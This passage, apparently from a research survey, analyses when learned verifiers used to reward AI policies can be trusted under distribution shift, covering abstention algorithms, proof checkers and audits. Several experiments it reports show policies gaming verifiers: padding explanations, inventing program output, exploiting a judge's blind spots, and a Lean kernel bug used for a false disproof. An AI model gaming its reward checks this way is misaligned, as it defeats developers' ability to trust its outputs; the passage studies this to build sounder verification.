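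The paper's bound on target error has three terms: the weighted source error, a penalty for target outputs in regions with little source data, and the error added by discarding information. Developers can estimate the first two but cannot observe the third. In the length example, the first two are zero and the third is 1. If a representation discards nothing, the third term is zero, but source and target data that did not overlap before still do not overlap.

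Matching can still work when the source and target have no support in common. The paper cites a task where the source images are plain handwritten digits and the target images are digits laid over random photographs, with no overlap in support. Earlier studies reported target accuracy above 55% with source training alone, above 80% when unlabelled target images were added, and above 95% with target labels.

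### What developers can check

Each of these assumptions has some consequences that developers can test before they have any labels from the new region.

| Assumption | Possible test | What stays untested |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | Look for similar labelled outputs with opposite labels | Whether labels change as slowly in the new region |
| Additive marks | Hide a familiar combination and predict it from the rest | Whether the new combination has an interaction |
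| Matching representation | Train a classifier to tell source from target by their features | Whether the same features imply the same label |

A failed test can refute the first two assumptions, but a passed test does not show that they hold where the verifier has no data. If source and target fail to match, this shows only that the features still separate them. Most of the bounds that Redko and colleagues survey also contain a term that developers cannot estimate.

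For reasoning and code, the definition of the task can give better support for a structural assumption. If a grading scheme defines the mark as the number of false lines plus the number of missing cases, the mark is additive in those two counts. But the definition does not guarantee that the learned verifier will count those faults correctly in an unfamiliar kind of solution.

### Abstaining where the candidates disagree

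Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, prove a guarantee for any target distribution, even one with no overlap with the source. The verifier may abstain, and the learner receives unlabelled target outputs before choosing where the verifier abstains. Without these outputs, a single accepted error is enough to make the method fail, because the target distribution could consist of that one output repeated. The learner can use the unlabelled outputs to detect a suspicious concentration of this kind.

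Their algorithm, Rejectron, starts from a set of candidate verifiers and assumes that one of them is always right.

1. It picks a candidate h that makes no errors on the labelled source outputs.
2. It looks for another candidate that agrees with h on all those outputs but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the target sample, counting only outputs that h still judges.
3. It makes the verifier abstain wherever the two disagree, then repeats the search until no such candidate remains.

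Every round removes more than a share ε of the target sample, so the search ends within 1/ε rounds. If h still misjudged more than ε of the sample at the end, the search would not have stopped. The perfect candidate agrees with h on the source outputs and disagrees with it on each of those errors, so the search would have found it or another such candidate. The algorithm never abstains on a labelled source output, so it rarely abstains on new outputs from the source.

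In the algebra example, the two candidate verifiers disagree on every list, so Rejectron abstains on every list.

Let v be the VC dimension of the candidate set, and suppose that the learner has n labelled source outputs and n unlabelled target outputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the verifier misjudges at most 2ε* of target outputs and abstains on at most ε* of source outputs, where

ε* = √(8v ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

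For v = 10 and δ = 0.01, a sample size of n = 100,000 limits target errors to about 20% and source abstentions to about 10%. With n = 10 million, the limits fall to 2.3% and 1.2%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some candidate sets the sum of the two rates can shrink no faster than √(v/n), whereas the error in ordinary learning without a shift shrinks roughly as v/n.

A related theorem covers a finite batch of outputs chosen by an adversary who knows the training data, the true labels, h and the algorithm, so it also covers outputs from a policy trained against h. But the algorithm determines where to abstain after the adversary has chosen the batch, so if the policy trains further against the resulting verifier, the developers have to run the algorithm again on the new outputs.

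The guarantee also assumes that one of the candidates is perfect. If the best candidate has an error rate of η on both source and target, no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and abstentions below the order of √η. If η is 1%, the combined rate could be around 10%.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested an unsupervised version of the algorithm on handwritten letters, with only lower-case letters in the training set. One target set repeated examples that the classifier got wrong, and another mixed in capitals. The method was highly accurate and abstained mostly on the repeated examples and the capitals.

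### Accepting or declining a whole batch

Rejectron needs a procedure that finds the best-fitting candidate for any labelled data set, which can be very slow to compute. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, look for guarantees with known running times. Their learner also receives labelled source outputs and unlabelled target outputs, but it either declines the whole target or returns a verifier for all of it. It must meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

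- Soundness: if the learner returns a verifier, the target error is at most ε.
- Completeness: if source and target are the same, the learner returns a verifier.

Soundness requires no assumption about the target distribution. Testing directly whether source and target are the same would take exponentially many samples in the number of features, even in simple cases. The main method of Klivans and colleagues compares only moments, which are averages of products of up to k features. If these match closely enough, the learner fits a degree-k polynomial to the source labels and uses its sign as the verdict.

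The method works when the true rule lies between two polynomials of degree k whose mean squared gap is small on the source. The squared gap is itself a polynomial, so if enough moments match between source and target, its mean is also small on the target. With 100 features and k = 4, the method has to compare about 4.6 million averages.

The running times below are for d features. A halfspace is a rule that accepts everything on one side of a flat boundary. "Perfect" means some rule in the class makes no errors on source or target.

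| True rule | Source distribution | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Halfspace through the origin | Isotropic log-concave | Polynomial in d/ε |
| Any halfspace, perfect | Standard Gaussian | d^O(log(1/ε)) |
| Any halfspace, imperfect | Gaussian, or uniform on yes/no features | d^Õ(1/ε²) |
| Intersection of ℓ halfspaces | Gaussian, or uniform on yes/no features | d^Õ(ℓ⁶/ε²) |
| Decision tree of size s | Uniform on yes/no features | d^O(log(s/ε)) |
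| Formula of size s and depth ℓ | Uniform on yes/no features | d^(√s · O(log(s/ε))^(5ℓ/2)) |

The results in the last four rows come from the polynomial method. For perfect halfspaces, the learner also locates the boundary precisely from the source labels, then checks that few target outputs fall in the narrow zone where the verdict is still uncertain. When no rule in the class is perfect, the guaranteed error also includes a multiple of the joint error, which no algorithm of this kind can avoid.

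Some classes, such as convex sets and monotone functions, are much harder to learn with a test for shift than without a shift. A function is monotone if switching a feature on can never turn acceptance into rejection. For both classes, ordinary learning takes time roughly exponential in √d, but Klivans and colleagues prove that learning with a test for shift takes time exponential in d.

These theorems do not cover a language model that judges proofs. The outputs it was trained on do not follow a Gaussian or uniform distribution, and no one has shown that correctness is a halfspace or a small decision tree in its features. A company could still compare the moments of new outputs with those of the training data and stop using the verifier when they differ, but it would have no proof that matching moments imply a low error.

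### When a detector cannot learn what is new

A more common approach is out-of-distribution detection, which involves training a detector on source outputs alone and abstaining whenever it classifies an output as new. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove that such detection is impossible in some settings and give necessary and sufficient conditions for it to succeed in some practical ones.

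If source and target can both produce the same output, no detector can always tell which of them it came from. Detection can also fail when their supports are disjoint. Suppose there are two million possible outputs. The source is uniform over an unknown half, and new outputs come uniformly from the other half. A sample of 10,000 source outputs covers at most 1% of the source half, and nothing in the sample distinguishes the remaining source outputs from the new ones. Averaged over all possible halves, the share of source outputs that the detector flags and the share of new outputs that it misses must add up to at least 99%, compared with 100% for flagging outputs by coin toss.

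In this example, a large enough sample would reveal the source half, but the size needed depends on the number of possible outputs. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) distinguishes uniform learnability, in which one sample size works for every case, from a weaker non-uniform kind. Several negative results become positive under the weaker requirement, but the paper proves that some problems with disjoint supports are not learnable in either sense.

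Rejectron avoids the difficulty because it does not have to recognize every new output. It uses unlabelled target outputs and abstains only where candidates that fit the source disagree. If all of them agree on a new output, their verdict is right, because the perfect candidate is one of them.

### Thresholds calibrated on old outputs

Developers can also make the verifier abstain when its score falls below a calibrated threshold. Wan and colleagues describe conformal prediction, which records a predictor's errors on held-out cases with known outcomes and uses a quantile of those errors as a margin for later predictions. The same idea can set the verifier's threshold. Suppose a company has 99 held-out wrong outputs and sets the threshold at the fifth-highest of their scores. If the next wrong output comes from the same pool, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking,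 so it has a 5% chance of scoring above the threshold.

The argument requires no assumption about the verifier, but the new output must come from the same pool as the held-out ones. Selection breaks this condition even when the policy stays fixed. If each wrong output has a 5% chance of passing and all 100 candidates for a problem are wrong, best-of-100 picks one that passes 99.4% of the time. Training a policy against the score can make the problem worse, because the policy can adopt a wrong strategy that always scores above the threshold. All its wrong outputs then pass, although the threshold was correct for the old pool. The company would need labels for the new outputs to recalibrate the threshold.

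### The price of abstaining

The theorem for Rejectron limits how often the verifier abstains on source outputs but sets no fixed limit for target outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the abstention rate on the target is at most the rate on the source plus the total variation distance between the two distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that source and target give to the same set of outputs. If lists make up 40% of the policy's outputs and the algebraic solutions keep their relative frequencies, the distance is 0.4. If the supports are disjoint, the distance is 1 and the verifier may abstain on every target output.

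The density-ratio bound also limits abstentions on familiar outputs. If the verifier abstains on 0.1% of source outputs, its abstentions on outputs with a ratio of at most 10 make up at most 1% of target outputs. Any abstentions beyond that 1% fall on outputs that are more than 10 times as common in the target as in the source, including completely new ones.

The verifier abstains on these outputs whether they are right or wrong. If nine in ten lists are complete, abstaining on all of them keeps the verifier from accepting the incomplete lists (4% of the policy's outputs), but also from accepting the complete ones (36%). If abstentions earn no reward, they discourage complete lists just as rejections do. If the developers instead leave these outputs out of the update, the policy gets no direct signal about which lists are complete.

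## Guarantees that rest on new labels or on a proved checker

When a verifier abstains on a new kind of output, people can label a sample of those outputs and train the next verifier on it. Developers can also use a checker that doesn't depend on labelled outputs, such as a program that checks formal proofs. With the first approach, people must label more outputs each time the policy finds something new. Proof checking works only for tasks that someone can state formally.

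### Labelling as the policy changes

In a relabelling loop, developers train the policy against the current verifier, have experts label a sample of the policy's latest outputs, and refit the verifier on all the labels collected so far. They then repeat the cycle. DeepSeek's team used such a loop for its proof verifier.

The best-known theorem about such loops is in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011). In imitation learning, a program learns to copy an expert. When a program learns to steer from an expert's driving, the data contain few examples of how to get back on the road, because the expert rarely leaves it. The paper addresses this problem with a method called dataset aggregation (DAgger). The program drives, the expert gives the right action for each situation the program reaches, and the program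 is retrained with these answers added to the data.

The same analysis applies to verifiers. Let Q_i be the distribution of the policy's outputs in round i, and e_i the error rate on Q_i of the verifier then in use. Suppose the refitting procedure is a no-regret learner, which means that its average error over N rounds exceeds that of the best fixed candidate by at most r_N, an amount that tends to zero. Then, apart from sampling error in the labels,

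(e_1 + … + e_N)/N ≤ ε_N + r_N,

where ε_N is the lowest average error that any single candidate achieves on Q_1 to Q_N.

The inequality holds for any sequence of distributions, including those of a policy that adapts to each new verifier, but it limits only the verifier's average error over the rounds. If the error is 1% in 19 rounds and 40% in the round when the policy starts to list cases, the average is just under 3%. None of the earlier labels are for outputs that list cases, so the two-worlds argument applies fully to that round. In theory, refitting on all the labels so far is a no-regret procedure when the loss function is strongly convex, but in practice the loss functions of large neural networks are not strongly convex.

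A textbook learning rule bounds the total number of errors. Suppose one of a million candidate verifiers is perfect. The learner judges each output by majority vote among the candidates that fit all the labels so far, and an expert then reveals the true label. Every error eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates, so the learner makes at most 19 errors, even if an adversary chooses the outputs. But the bound doesn't limit when the errors occur, so the nineteenth could come after a million correct verdicts.

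If experts label a random 1% of outputs, and the learner updates only on the errors they find, the experts still find at most 19 errors. Each error has a 1% chance of being labelled, so the expected total number of errors is at most 1,900.

Both results require true labels. In DeepSeek's last two rounds, the labels came from an automated procedure built on the verifier, so neither result applies to those rounds. Without such a guarantee, refitting a verifier can make it worse.

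### When every error is cheap

Whether 1,900 errors are acceptable depends on how much harm one error does. Paul Christiano's *low stakes alignment* considers the case in which a small number of an AI system's decisions never matters much. Developers can then keep labeling what the system currently does and retraining it. They don't have to foresee how its inputs or outputs will change, because a new situation causes only a few errors before the next update. Christiano does not expect this assumption to hold in practice, and uses it to separate out an easier part of the alignment problem.

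At ten cents each, 1,900 errors cost $190. The same bound on errors is inadequate if one of them could delete a hospital's patient records.

The harm from a verifier's mistakes depends on all the errors it makes before the next update. Suppose a verifier judges 100,000 outputs a day and developers refit it weekly. If a wrong strategy makes up 0.1% of outputs and the verifier always accepts it, the verifier accepts 700 wrong outputs before the first refit. During training, such errors often do little harm if developers discover the problem before they release the policy, because they can go back to an earlier version.

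Small errors can also add up to a large one. Christiano describes a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. If people cannot understand what an AI system is doing, the situation can still get worse one piece at a time. Retraining does not prevent this, because the labelers would not recognize each step as an error.

### A labelling budget

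Developers can correct how the verifier scores a strategy only after that strategy appears in the labelled sample. By the 3/n estimate given earlier, they need about 3,000 random audits for a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a strategy that the policy uses in 0.1% of its outputs. One example is rarely enough to retrain a verifier, however, and the output in that example may happen to be correct.

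| What the audits should find, with 95% probability | Random audits |
|---|---|
| At least one output that uses the strategy | about 3,000 |
| At least ten such outputs | about 15,700 |
| At least one wrong output, if a tenth of them are wrong | about 30,000 |

At half an hour per output, 3,000 audits take 1,500 hours of expert time, most of a working year. Developers would have to repeat the audits after every round in which the policy might have begun producing a new kind of output.

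A successful strategy takes fewer audits to find later in training, because it becomes more common. Suppose training doubles the strategy's odds every 20 steps. After 140 steps it makes up about 11% of outputs, and 25 audits are enough to find it with the same probability. Waiting until then saves labels, but the verifier accepts more errors.

A detector for unfamiliar outputs can also reduce the number of audits needed. If the strategy makes up 10% of the outputs that the detector flags, 29 audits of flagged outputs are enough. Developers still need some random audits, because a strategy whose outputs resemble the old ones may never trigger the detector. The labels from these audits can also correct the policy directly, as in the method of Moya and colleagues.

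### Why a proof checker can judge an unfamiliar strategy

A sound checker never accepts a wrong output, whatever process produced it. The clearest examples are proof assistants, programs that let people write theorems and proofs as code. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one with every step checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean, a widely used proof assistant, relies on a small trusted program, the kernel, to check proofs from untrusted sources (Subramanian, 2026, *Lecture 14*).

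The argument for soundness is by induction on the steps of a proof. The axioms are true, and each rule of inference gives a true conclusion when its premises are true, so the conclusion of a proof of any length is true. The argument does not depend on a training sample or a distribution of proofs. It covers a strategy that nobody has used before, because that strategy is a new sequence of the same rules.

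Proof assistants enforce this in different ways. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) describes an approach that goes back to the computer scientist Robin Milner. The proof assistant has a data type for theorems, and the only way to create a value of that type is to apply a rule of inference.

For the algebra problem, a suitable formal statement is that a natural number x satisfies x² + 21 = 10x exactly when x is 3 or 7. The kernel rejects a proof that checks only 1 to 5, because it doesn't cover larger numbers. It accepts a proof that checks 1 to 9 and rules out everything from 10 upwards, provided the proof also covers 0, which Lean counts as a natural number. The kernel can distinguish these proofs without labelled lists because it applies the arithmetic that rules out the false labellings in the two-worlds argument.

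### Hundreds of new proofs, and what they prove

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers that its model had written. The papers address open problems, so nobody could have trained a verifier on labelled solutions to them. About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

OpenAI has withdrawn three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, since one kind of mistake accounts for all three. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) add in *On mass-produced math* that 14 other proofs needed repairs, which they consider normal in frontier mathematics.

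The kernel guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement is the one the author intended. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that 42% of the results had a complete Lean certificate, but that no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Xena later reported that in around 38 of 290 cases, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary of the paper.

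Some errors in a formal statement are harmless because they make the statement impossible to prove. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that omits the condition excluding zero. This version is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the kernel would reject any proof of it. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) compares three Lean versions of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. One is faithful. Another is false because it omits the condition that the set is nonempty. The third is trivially true and has nothing to do with maxima. Only this last kind of mistake can lead to an accepted error.

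In the algebra problem, "every solution is 3, 7 or 8" is also true, and the kernel would accept a proof of it. If a policy writes both the statement and the proof and is rewarded whenever the kernel accepts the proof, training favours statements that are easy to prove. *FormalEvolve* (2026) audited statements that three automatic methods had translated and a prover had then proved. All three methods produced severe mismatches, including statements about the wrong object and statements with no real content.

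Experts make mistakes in formal statements too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues wrote 50 statements by hand over ten months and reviewed each one. An audit by AI models then found mistakes in 11 of them. In another seven cases, it found that the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, that the theorem needed to be true. The team corrected the mistakes before releasing the statements.

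Checking a statement can be a large task. Xena discusses a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and includes the remark that its writer had met no one who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Still, developers have to check a statement only once, and that check covers every proof of it, whatever strategy the policy uses. An audit of outputs doesn't extend to new outputs in this way. However, if the developers use a language model to decide whether the statement is faithful, they are again relying on a learned verifier, and support mismatch can affect its judgment of unfamiliar statements.

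A formal proof may also differ from the argument that the policy wrote in words. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write this argument in Lean, the chatbot corrected the mistake without saying so, and its code passed Lean's check.

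Bastounis and colleagues found a subtler difference between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time. One estimate uses four extra derivatives of a function in the written proof but needs five in Lean. The theorem is proved either way. But if the task is to write a correct explanation for human readers, the kernel's acceptance of a Lean translation does not establish that the explanation is correct.

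### Errors in the checker

The soundness proof covers the logical rules, but the kernel is a program that may not implement them correctly. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, that exploited a missing check in the kernel. De Moura (2026) reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the logic itself was sound and that the developers posted a fix within an hour of receiving a small example of the bug.

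Lean users can run a second, independently written checker to guard against such bugs. An older version of nanoda, the main independent checker, also accepted the false proof, because of a different bug. Machine Logic questioned the value of independent checkers because its author knew of no case in which one had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. But two days later, De Moura reported that an OpenAI model had found several more mistakes in the Lean kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them.

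The developers then applied formal proof to the checker. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, introduces con-leche, the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proved consistent. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it cannot accept a contradiction if the set theory is consistent. This rules out programming mistakes in the kernel, but not in the compiler or the software that runs the compiled program. A second version, written in Rust, uses a different compiler, so the same compiler bug is unlikely to affect both.

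When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians checked it with the proof checker con-leche. Breitner, who supervised the work on the checker, had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unprompted (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). A policy that trains against a kernel for long enough could still find a bug by accident, so the guarantee depends on whether the kernel implements the rules correctly.

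### Unit tests

A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Like a proof checker, it has no training distribution, and it can show that the program gives the expected result on that input regardless of how the program works. But as with a learned verifier, concluding that the program is right on other inputs requires extrapolation.

If the tests are a random sample of the inputs that matter, the extrapolation has a guarantee. By the same 3/n estimate, a program that passes 1,000 random tests fails, with 95% confidence, on less than about 0.3% of inputs. This holds however the program works, as long as nobody used these tests to choose it. If the policy picks the best of a million programs written before the tests were drawn, the limit rises to about 1.7%, by the same reasoning as the theorem for held-out accuracy. If the policy trains against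 a fixed set of tests, it can learn to give the expected answers on those inputs alone, and passing the tests then guarantees nothing about other inputs.

A proof removes the need to extrapolate from training data. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes a general-purpose AI that converted zlib, a widely used compression library, from C to Lean. The converted code passed the test suite, and the AI then proved it correct for every possible input. This guarantee, too, is relative to a formal specification of what the code should do. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) notes that errors in specifications can be as dangerous as errors in the software.

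Theorems about training with automatic rewards may not establish how good the checker is. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) proves that a policy's average reward on new prompts is close to its reward on the training prompts if the change to its parameters compresses well. With 10,000 training prompts, ten outputs per prompt and a change that compresses to 100 bits, the two rewards differ by at most about 8 percentage points, with 95% confidence.

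The theorem requires the new prompts to come from the same distribution and takes the reward function as given, so it assumes that the checker already works on whatever the policy writes for those prompts. In the digit experiment of Moya and colleagues, a bound of this kind could have confirmed the final policy's high reward even though almost all its answers were wrong. For prompts from a different distribution, Zhu, Alur and Kang need a labelled set from that distribution.

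### Models that prove their own answers

A policy can supply a proof with each answer even outside a proof assistant. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, call a model self-proving if it convinces a fixed checker that its answers are right. The model and the checker may exchange several messages, and the checker may use random numbers. The checker must be sound on every input, meaning that no model, however capable or deceptive, can convince it of a wrong answer with more than a small probability s.

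One of their examples is the greatest common divisor. For 212 and 159, the model gives 53 as its answer, with the coefficients 1 and −1. The checker confirms that 53 divides both numbers and that 1 · 212 − 1 · 159 = 53. Any common divisor of 212 and 159 must divide the left side of that equation, so it divides 53 and cannot be larger. A model that answers 1 cannot pass the check, because every whole-number combination of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53. The check does not depend on how the model found the coefficients.

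Suppose the model convinces the checker on a share α of inputs from some distribution. The checker accepts wrong answers on at most a share s of inputs, so the model is right on at least a share α − s. If the inputs change, the checker may accept fewer answers, because α is an average over the old inputs, but it will still accept wrong answers on at most a share s.

Optimization can exploit a checker that uses random numbers by trying repeatedly. If s, the chance that the checker accepts a wrong answer, is 1/2, a wrong answer soon passes. Repeating the check 40 times with fresh random numbers, and requiring it to pass every time, reduces s to about one in a trillion. Even a million attempts then have only about a one-in-a-million chance of getting a wrong answer accepted.

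### The price of soundness

A checker is complete if it accepts every correct output. Sound checkers are usually incomplete, because an output can be correct without a proof that the checker can process. By October 2, 2026, AI systems had submitted accepted formal proofs for 40 of the 50 theorems that Browning and colleagues had stated. The other ten are also published theorems, but a training reward that required a formal proof would have been zero for them. The 50 theorems came from 207 papers, and for 30 of those papers, writing the missing definitions alone would be a major research project.

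Developers might instead try to make a learned verifier nearly sound by raising its threshold. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) studies the tradeoff between blocking unsafe changes and accepting safe ones, for gates that decide whether an AI system may change its own parameters. If the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow two bell curves one standard deviation apart, a threshold that lets through one in a million unsafe changes accepts only about 87 in a million safe ones. The same calculation applies to right and wrong outputs.

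The comparison in Scrivens does not support a general difference between classifiers and proof-based gates, though the paper concludes that the gates escape a limit that classifiers face. The classifiers use only features on which safe and unsafe changes overlap, while the sound gate uses the full parameters and accepts any change smaller than a fixed radius. The gate is also a yes/no rule, but the overlap assumption fails for the quantity it measures, because no change within the radius is unsafe. It succeeds because it has better information, including a proved bound on how fast behaviour can change with the parameters. In the test on the language model GPT-2, that bound was only an estimate. All 50 sampled changes within the radius were safe, which by itself does not rule out a failure rate of about 6%.

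Even a perfect proof checker must refuse some safe programs. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a checker that accepts a program only if it has a finite certificate of safety. One program it must refuse searches for a certificate of its own safety, performs a forbidden action if it finds one, and otherwise does nothing. If a certificate existed, the program would be unsafe, so a sound checker cannot accept one. The search therefore never succeeds, and the program is safe but has no certificate. The program is longer than the checker by only a constant.

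The proof is correct and uses a standard argument from the theory of computation, but it concerns the worst case. Random programs rarely caused the problem in Pérez-Acle's simulations. The theorem also concerns a checker that receives programs written by someone else, including programs designed to defeat it. A policy can choose which program to write, and to solve a task it needs only one correct program that it can also prove correct.

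## Experiments in which the true answer is always known

Exact checkers also help researchers study verifiers that are not exact. In a task where a program computes the true label of every output, researchers can train a policy against a less accurate verifier and record both the true label and the verifier's verdict at every step. They then know which wrong outputs the verifier accepted and which correct ones it rejected, even when the policy starts to produce outputs that nobody foresaw. In many of these experiments, the researchers chose the verifier's errors. Such experiments show how a given error affects training, but not how often a learned verifier would make it.

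### Random and systematic errors

A verifier's errors are random if their probability depends only on whether the output is right or wrong, and systematic if it also depends on what the output contains. A policy can learn to write whatever triggers a systematic error, but it can't make a random error more likely by changing its wording.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, studied mainly random errors. They trained the language model Qwen3 8B on short Python problems with three unit tests each, and treated the test results as the truth. The model wrote a group of programs for each problem, and the verifier reversed every test result in the group with a set probability, the noise rate. Without noise, the model scored 0.890 late in training, where 1 means that every program passes every test. At the tested noise rates up to 20%, the score stayed within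 one percentage point of that. The 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true loss could be somewhat larger. The score was 2 points lower at 30% noise and much lower at 40% and above.

The researchers trained with GRPO, which scores each program relative to its group, so reversing all the results turns a program's advantage A into −A. Its average advantage is then

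(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A.

At p = 0.2, the average push has 60% of its normal strength and still favours the better programs. It disappears only at p = 0.5. (GRPO also limits large updates, so the scaling is not exact in practice.)

This tolerance depends on errors that cancel out over time. Plesner and colleagues drew new noise whenever a problem came up again, and they note that this does not model a verifier's persistent blind spots. They also replaced the tests with language models that predicted the test results. The policy's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 with real tests and 0.487 before training. These are single runs, and the two verifiers differ in how many errors they make and which ones.

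*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* added several kinds of error to an exact checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The two policies had 1.7 billion and 7 billion parameters.

| Error added to the checker | True accuracy during training |
|---|---|
| Random errors at moderate rates | Rises more slowly to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | Rises more slowly to a similar level |
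| Accepts wrong answers close to the true one | Stops rising at a lower level |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stops rising at a lower level |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

With "Certainly", the policies opened with the word and then did mostly correct arithmetic. With "python", they wrote a program and made up its output. For the sum above, one answer was −33.054 instead of 79.637. Made-up results earned full reward, so calculating correctly could not increase it.

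The checker's initial error rate did not predict the outcome. Accuracy could collapse completely even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start. This result, like the digit experiment, goes against the theory in *Rate or Fate?*, which predicts the outcome from average error rates. In another comparison, a checker that accepted wrong answers on only one side of the true value caused a collapse, while one that accepted them on both sides made more errors but caused only a plateau.

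Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, simulated a robot arm that puts a cube in a tray. A script controls the arm, and the policy is a probability distribution over the script's settings, such as the height at which the arm releases the cube. After each batch of 100 attempts, the researchers refitted the distribution to the attempts that the judge, a vision-language model, had accepted based on a camera image. In a control condition, they shuffled the judge's acceptances among the successful attempts, and separately among the failed ones. Each batch kept the same number of wrongly accepted failures, but which failures were accepted no longer depended on how they looked.

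The largest difference appeared with an 8-billion-parameter judge and a low camera in front of the tray. From there, a cube behind the tray is hard to distinguish from one inside it, and the judge had accepted all 17 such failures in an earlier test. The policy trained on the judge's real verdicts left the cube behind the tray in 15.4% of final attempts, compared with 1.2% for the policy trained on shuffled verdicts. Overall success was 75.8% with real verdicts and 92.8% with shuffled ones. Guan and colleagues tested eight combinations of judge, task and camera, with five runs each, and found a clear difference in four of them. The two policies diverge after the first batch, so the judge's total number of errors can also differ between conditions.

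### Seven flawed verifiers

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a program can grade explanations exactly. The policy has to explain the decisions of a gate, a program that allows or blocks requests from software agents. Each request has ten features, such as the tool and the user's role, and there are 124,416 possible combinations, few enough to compute the gate's decision for every one. The exact verifier can therefore find every minimal sufficient reason, a set of features that settles the decision whatever the other features are, but no longer does so if any feature is removed from the set.

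The true quality of an explanation is the harmonic mean of its precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R), minus penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal sufficient reason. Recall is the share of features in the best-matching reason that the explanation cites.

The researchers then made seven flawed versions of this verifier. Before training, they measured each version's selection error, which is the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations of different quality, with ties counting as half. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against each version for 150 steps. The policy's true quality on 96 test cases was 0.731 at the start. Where the table gives two final values, they come from two runs.

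| Verifier | Selection error | True quality after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Uses rules with one rule missing | 0.02–0.04 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Cannot distinguish some related features | 0.03 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language model extracts the cited features | 0.09 | 0.865 |
| Misreads each feature with probability 5% | 0.04 | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature with probability 15% | 0.14 | 0.678, 0.648 |
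| Misreads each feature with probability 30% | 0.31 | 0.641 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.50 | 0.714 |
| Checks only recall | 0.13 | 0.692 |
| Checks only whether the cited features settle the decision | 0.21 | 0.667, 0.639 |

The verifier in the last row is lenient because citing extra features never lowers its score. In one run, it gave the final policy 0.940 on the test cases, although true quality had fallen to 0.667. The policy had learned to pad its explanations, raising the average number of cited features from 6.0 to 7.5. If an explanation cites eight features, including the only three that matter, its precision is 3/8 and its recall is 1, so its true quality is about 0.55, but the lenient verifier gives it the maximum score.

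The verifier that checked only recall led to the same padding. With the verifier that checked only the decision, almost every explanation stated the right decision and earned the same reward. GRPO compares rewards within a group, so in 137 of 150 steps it had no differences in reward to learn from.

Four of the flaws did little harm: the missing rule, the merged features, the language-model extractor and the 5% misreading rate. Verifiers with these flaws often gave the wrong score but usually ranked explanations in the right order, which is what training within groups requires. The language-model extractor had looked lenient early in training, so the researchers informally expected the policy to exploit it. When measured on sample explanations, however, the verifier was slightly strict and made few ranking errors, and this measurement predicted the outcome better than the early impression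 did.

The damage from 15% noise doesn't necessarily contradict Plesner and colleagues' finding that a 20% noise rate is tolerable, because the two rates measure different things. With ten features and a 15% chance of misreading each, the verifier misreads at least one feature in 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%, of explanations, and its errors vary between explanations in the same group. Reversing a whole group changes only the sign of the differences between its members. When Plesner and colleagues instead reversed 10% of individual test results independently, the final score was 0.852, compared with 0.884 without noise and 0.883 when they reversed 10% of whole groups.

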